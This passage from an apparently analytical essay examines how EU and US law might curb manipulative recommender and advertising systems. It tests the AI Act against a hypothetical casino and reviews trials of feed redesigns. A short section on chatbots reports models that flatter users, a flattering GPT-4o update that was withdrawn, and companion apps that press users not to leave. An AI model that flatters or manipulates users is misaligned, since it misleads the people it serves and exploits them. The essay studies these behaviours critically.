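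In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) welcomes the November finding, which closely matches Amnesty International's research on how TikTok's feed can draw children into videos about depression and suicide. She wants binding rules rather than quick fixes for one company, because many leading platforms share the same design. The TikTok case supports her argument, because the Commission took two years from opening the proceedings to reach even a preliminary view on addictive design.

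### Testing the AI Act on a casino's adverts

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban applies only when several conditions hold at once.

Suppose an online casino uses an advertising system to increase customers' deposits. The system learns that some customers deposit more if an offer arrives late at night, just after they have lost, and that they respond to the message "Your free spins expire in ten minutes", although the same offer returns every night. To measure the effect, the casino withholds the messages from a random group. Within an hour, 12% of the customers who get a message make a deposit, compared with 7% of the others.

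| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | The casino's system | Does it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system | It learns the timing and wording from customers' responses | Yes |
| Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The deadline is false | Yes |
| Materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Customers decide in a hurry, on false information | Probably |
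| Causes a decision people would not otherwise have taken | Deposits rise from 7% to 12% | Yes for the group |
| Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Depends on how much customers lose | Uncertain |

The casino probably could not defend itself by saying that it never intended to manipulate anyone and that the system found the tactic by itself. Article 5 covers systems with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and under the Commission's guidelines a system can fall under the ban even if it learned manipulative techniques without its provider intending this. Carroll and colleagues treat intent in much the same way.

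Proving causation is harder for one customer than for the group. Of every 12 deposits that follow a message, about seven would have happened anyway, so a customer who deposited after a message would probably have done so without it. The provision also covers groups of people, so a regulator can rely on the casino's own test.

The condition on harm excludes most advertising. Losing €20 is unlikely to count as significant harm, but losing a month's rent might. If the same system used the same false deadline to sell running shoes, it would mislead just as many people, but Article 5 would almost certainly not apply. Consumer law would still prohibit the false deadline.

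The case also becomes much weaker if the casino removes the false deadline and sends a truthful offer when a loss has made the customer most responsive. This is the purest example of reward-based influence because the offer influences the customer only through its timing. A regulator would have to argue that the timing alone is "purposefully manipulative". Freshfields likewise notes that the AI Act covers addictive features only if they are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, which an ordinary feed with autoplay would probably not be.

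Article 5(1)(b) is a separate prohibition that does not require deception. The system must exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, and significant harm is still required. Customers in heavy debt would count as vulnerable, but those who are merely tired and upset after a loss probably would not. If most people who gamble late at night after losing were in debt, a regulator could argue that a system targeting them exploited their debt, even if it had no record of that debt.

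### Protected data and inferred brain responses

A law about data can apply even if nobody can show that an advert worked. Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban adverts based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. The Digital Services Act already has similar rules for online platforms, so Article 12 would mainly affect other traders. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article would require traders to collect extra data to find out, so a company that avoids learning its customers' ages is less likely to break the rules on minors.

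The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. In Wynn-Williams's example, a girl sees a beauty advert after deleting a selfie. Article 12 would protect her if the trader knew that she was 16. If she was 19, it would protect her only if the system used sensitive data. A regulator could still try to show that the advert to the 19-year-old was unfair under the Act's general rules, but would have to prove an effect on her choices.

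Some laws protect neural data, which might seem to be the category that best fits reward-based influence. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar rules in 2025. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain data.

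However, these laws mostly protect measurements. California defines neural data as information from measuring activity in a person's nervous system that is "not inferred from nonneural information". Applied to the methods in the brain-scan and steering experiments, that definition gives these results:

| Information | Neural data in California? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EEG recording of a volunteer watching an advert | Yes | It measures the nervous system |
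| Settings in a brain-encoding model fitted to one person's scans | Arguably | They derive from measurements of that person |
| The same model's prediction for a typical viewer | No | It comes from the video and describes no particular person |
| A customer's learning rate, estimated from clicks | No | Someone inferred it from nonneural information |

Inferred brain responses generally do not count as neural data. If a company scans 30 volunteers to help choose an advert, the law protects the volunteers but not the millions of people who later see the advert. Colorado's law is narrower in one respect, because it covers biological data, including neural data, only when a company uses it or intends to use it to identify someone, which advertisers rarely need brain data to do.

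A customer's estimated learning rate is still personal data under EU law, and under California law if the company links it to that customer. Some inferences also get stronger protection, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal sensitive information. A prediction that someone is a compulsive gambler would therefore probably be health data, but a prediction that someone enjoys suspense would not, even if it were more useful for selling.

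UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader. It covers brain recordings and other data from which someone could infer a mental state, such as eye movements. It also warns against commercial manipulation, including marketing to people while they sleep. Its aims might extend to a learning rate estimated from clicks, but the recommendation is not binding, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

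### Companies, campaigns and foreign states

These laws also differ in which sponsors they bind. The EU's rules on unfair practices apply to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, so in principle they cover a shoe company in Vietnam. The Digital Fairness Act would keep that scope. A political party, church or government that wants to change people's opinions is generally not acting as a trader, so it could use the same advertising system without breaking consumer law.

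An EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Political adverts must carry a label that names the sponsor. Anyone who targets them online using personal data must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained explicit consent to use it for political advertising. The regulation bans both profiling with sensitive data and targeting people who are more than a year below voting age. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for adverts about it. Acronym, the American group that used statistical models to select 2 million persuadable voters, would have needed each voter's consent to do the same in the EU.

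Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply with the regulation. Their withdrawal makes it harder to buy personalised political exposure openly, but it does not affect ordinary posts promoted by a recommender system, which is how most of Georgescu's support on TikTok spread. If the regulation had been in force in 2024, it would have applied to the influencers in Romania who took money for unlabelled videos about an ideal president. It would have been harder to apply to unpaid supporters who shared ready-made clips, because it does not cover personal opinions.

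Article 5 of the AI Act is unusual because it applies whatever the sponsor is selling. It would cover a party's chatbot as well as a casino's, and even someone using the system from outside the EU if its output is used in the EU. But a political campaign would rarely meet the requirement of significant harm, since nobody has settled whether a changed vote can be such a harm to the voter.

United States law also treats commercial and political influence differently. Federal consumer law prohibits unfair and deceptive practices in commerce, whereas the First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection. Foreign nationals may not spend money on American elections, but investigators can enforce that rule only if they can find out who paid.

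A foreign state is hard to punish even when investigators identify it. It can ignore a fine, and its staff are usually beyond the reach of the courts. Under a sanctions regime set up in 2024, the EU can freeze assets and refuse people entry over Russian destabilisation, including information campaigns. That may deter a contractor who owns property in the EU, but probably not an intelligence service. In Romania, VIGINUM could not identify the sponsor of one of the offers to influencers, so regulators have concentrated on TikTok, which has offices in the EU, revenue to lose and a legal duty to deal with risks to elections.

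## Design changes and how they have performed in tests

The European Commission wants TikTok to rank videos less by viewing time and more by what users say they want. Other platforms have tried versions of this, and some have published their results.

### Ranking by survey answers

A platform cannot ask every user about every video, so it surveys some users and predicts the remaining answers. Meta asks randomly chosen Facebook Reels viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. A small model learns to predict these ratings, partly from the main system's predictions of what the user will do, and its estimate becomes a term in each video's ranking score. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a test with over 10 million users, in which high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose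 by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a week-long test on another short-video platform that also raised both satisfaction and watch time.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, another Meta project, asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. If p is the predicted chance of a "likely" or "very likely" answer, the ranking score changes as follows:

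- if p is above 0.76, add α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β(0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score alone

Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5. A clip of a street fight has a score of 0.60 and a p of 0.18, so its score drops to 0.50. A clip about bicycle repair has a score of 0.55 and a p of 0.80, so its score rises to 0.60 and it now ranks above the fight clip.

In a 14-day test with Meta users, this method raised sessions per user by 0.03%. Reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%.

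Asking users how likely they are to return measures something closer to wanting than to liking. Someone who can't stay away from an app, and wishes they could, would truthfully answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues tested which survey answers help predict whether a user comes back the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised the prediction's accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding the answer to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%. A company that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts retention would therefore discard the one that comes closest to measuring whether people liked what they saw.

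### Quality signals and long-term use

Platforms also score items for quality, for example by detecting clickbait, and these scores are the same for every viewer. Ranking by quality often reduces engagement at first. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on what happens later, drawn from the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

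| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity down after two years |

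Such reversals are unusual. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, a team would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. The experts named changes to content quality as one of the few exceptions. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, so a company following its normal practice could easily reject a change like YouTube's.

*SaFRO* (2026) reports a similar pattern at Kuaishou, which tested a satisfaction-based ranking of search results on 10% of search traffic for two months. This ranking retained more users than an engagement-based one, and the gap kept growing.

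These results are encouraging for efforts to reduce clickbait, but they are not evidence of less compulsive use, because each company counted increased use of its product as success.

### An independent test of five rankings

Researchers can also change a ranking without the platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to alter Facebook, Reddit and X feeds in an experiment with 9,386 Americans over six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the ordinary feeds, and the rest got one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, and another added news from credible sources.

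On average, the five new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The increase on X is evidence against the idea that every platform's ranking already keeps users active for as long as possible.

However, users reported a slightly worse experience (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Well-being did not change detectably. The last survey drew 3,739 responses. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the experiment may have missed larger effects on people who mostly scroll on their phones.

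None of the five rankings used the individual's stated wishes. Using them would probably change feeds a great deal. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), the feeds that young adults put together for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a system that builds a feed from goals the user writes in plain language, such as seeing more local news. This comes closest to asking people what they want, but it requires them to make the effort to write it down.

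### Penalising changes in taste

A recommender that ranks items by survey responses can still learn to change what users want if the changed users give better ratings. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating these shifts and penalizing the recommender for causing them.

1. Train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, so that it estimates each user's preferences and how they change. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
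2. Use the model to simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender, before any real user meets it.
3. Simulate how they would develop under a baseline without the recommender's influence.
4. For each item the user chooses, compare how engaging it is under the two sets of preferences. A large gap means that the item appeals mainly because the recommender has changed the user.
5. Penalise the gap in training.

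They use two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop with a random feed. The recommender then maximises

e(now) + ν₁e(start) + ν₂e(random)

where e is how engaging an item is under each set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. With both weights at 1, this equals three times e(now) minus the two gaps.

Suppose a feed has given someone a taste for betting.

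| | Now | At the start | After a random feed | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betting clip | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Cooking clip | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

An ordinary recommender shows the betting clip, and the penalised one shows the cooking clip.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, in a setting designed to reward manipulation. The table gives total engagement, judged by each set of preferences.

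| Recommender | Now | At the start | After a random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by showing items that its users would not originally have wanted. Adding the penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. When they trained the recommender entirely on the learned model of users, as a real company would probably have to, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%.

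Nobody has found a satisfactory baseline. Initial preferences are a poor one because people are supposed to change, and a penalty based on them would count a new love of jazz against the recommender that introduced it. An earlier recommender may also have produced those preferences. A random feed allows for change, but hardly anyone would tolerate one, and what it shows depends on what people happen to upload. The ideal comparison would be with a person who could look through everything available and choose freely, but nobody can do this, so the data doesn't exist.

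The penalty also doesn't stop a system from exploiting weaknesses that users already have. Gorman and Armstrong's simulated viewers never changed, so a recommender that exploited their taste for cliffhangers would incur no penalty.

### Limits, pauses and defaults

Changes to the interface make it easier to stop using an app without changing how it ranks content. The strongest evidence is for limits that people set themselves, which cut use by 16% in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which teenagers could easily dismiss, barely changed how long they spent on the app.

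In 2023 Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen studied 280 users of one sec, an app that adds a pause before another app opens, giving people a chance to change their minds. The users gave up on opening the other app 36% of the time, and over six weeks they tried to open it 37% less often. However, they had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and the study had no comparison group. In a small experiment with 76 American Netflix users, Schaffner and colleagues found that switching off autoplay shortened sessions and reduced daily viewing. Stopping between episodes is probably easier than stopping between ten-second clips, so the effect on a feed could differ.

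*Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development* proposes design limits that vary with age, with no infinite scroll for children aged 8 to 11 and some friction on scrolling and autoplay for those aged 12 to 15. Nobody has tested this scheme. The paper acknowledges that brain development varies between individuals, so age is an imperfect guide to who needs which protection.

Replacing the personalised feed is a bigger change. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an "information diet" experiment in which Chinese students used chronological feeds, subscriptions and posts from friends for 14 days. The analysis covered 100 students in this group and 100 who carried on as usual.

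| Students on the diet | Before | Day 7 | Day 14 | A week after it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth of topics seen | 2.14 | 2.31 | 2.48 | 2.22 |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.28 | 3.92 | 3.72 |

Assuming every topic a student ticked counts equally, the logarithmic breadth score rose from the equivalent of about 8.5 topics out of 24 to about 12, then fell back to about 9. The students felt less in control at first, probably because they had to find things for themselves. A one-week trial would have ended at that low point.

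The results may overstate the diet's benefits. Zhu and Wang excluded 32 people who withdrew or did not follow the rules. If most of them were in the diet group, the averages leave out the students who found it hardest. The scores are also self-reported, and students who have to search for content may simply remember more of what they saw.

Removing personalisation has other drawbacks. In 2020, switching users to roughly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. The switch also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook, because the usual ranking had filtered some of them out.

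Few people use optional settings. Most platforms at the workshop behind that paper said that only a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than choosing whom to follow. An internal Meta document about hiding like counts gives the clearest comparison between optional and default settings. Only 0.72% of users turned the feature on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default.

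Hiding like counts by default made hidden counts almost fifty times as common as offering an off switch did, which is a strong argument against laws that require only an off switch. But 65% of users turned the counts back on, so inertia doesn't fully explain their choices. The benefit was also small. An Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being.

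An interface change can also affect what the recommender learns. When people showed interest in the sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied, the feed responded by showing them more celebrity videos. A pop-up outside the feed would avoid this particular problem.

### Changing what chatbots do

Developers can train a chatbot not to flatter users by giving it examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 with Google models that are now very old, and the models then agreed less often with users' false statements. Other rewards in training can counteract this approach. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on user approval, adding safety examples hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. A company that keeps training on thumbs-up clicks may need to change that signal as well, as OpenAI promised to do after withdrawing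 its flattering update to GPT-4o.

Keeping adverts out of answers has better support. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, removing the chatbot's sales instructions reduced how often people chose sponsored books about six times as much as adding a warning and labels did. OpenAI has promised to keep adverts separate from answers in ChatGPT, and outsiders could check this by asking the same questions from accounts with and without adverts and comparing the answers.

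When a user says goodbye, a companion app can just say goodbye back, as the wellness app Flourish did when De Freitas and colleagues tested it. It is unknown whether an app loses returning customers by doing this. If replies that pressure people to stay were banned, a regulator could enforce the ban fairly cheaply by running simulated goodbyes, as those researchers did.

### Outside checks

The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request internal data on systemic risks. X's €120 million fine was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Outsiders can use automated accounts and browser extensions to study a feed without permission, but they can't see the signals behind it. Meta's settlement with the states provides for an auditor with access to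 Meta's systems, but probably not for public reports.

Other checks are only proposals. One is the audit for covert steering by George and colleagues, which has no published error rate yet. Another is "neuroethical auditing", in which algorithms that may alter people's emotional states would undergo a psychiatric risk assessment before release.

Most evidence of harm arrives after millions of people have used a product, which is the case for auditing it before release, but such an audit has no agreed measure, comparison or pass mark. Changes to ranking typically move well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and an auditor would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. The audited version would also soon be out of date. YouTube tests around 100 changes to its ranking model a week, and a recommender keeps learning from its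 users after release. Repeated checks on a random sample of real users would suit such systems better than a single audit before release.

### Gaming and lost revenue

Sceptics object that people will game any new signal, and that operators will lose money by adopting it. People do game some signals. Twitter users have reported posts strategically to advance a cause, and platforms now limit how much such reports count or give more weight to those from trusted users. But engagement is no harder to game. In 2019 Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages aimed at American identity groups, and that these pages mostly reposted material that had already done well.

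Surveys of randomly chosen users are harder to manipulate than engagement, because fake accounts can comment on every video but cannot choose who is surveyed. Fake engagement could still affect the results indirectly, since Meta's model for predicting survey answers uses the main system's engagement predictions as inputs. Predictions of survey answers are also rough, and one platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

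Participants in the workshop noted that the operator can also game a survey by trying different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a change it already wanted. Publishing all the questions it tried, with their results, would make this harder.

How much revenue a platform loses depends on the design change. Dropping engagement-based ranking is expensive, as the chronological feeds showed. Adding surveys or quality signals to that ranking has cost little and has sometimes increased use. In a Lawfare article, people who have worked at and studied large platforms argue that companies already look beyond engagement because they want their platforms to last.

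Companies mostly publish successes and tend to keep changes that raise retention, so the published record contains few remedies that made users better off and the company poorer. Stray and colleagues' experiment is a useful exception because the platforms had no say in it. Its effects on time spent were small and mixed, but it did not test a ranking meant to reduce compulsive use. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on these apps. If that is right, a remedy that removed those problems would greatly reduce use, and operators would have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.
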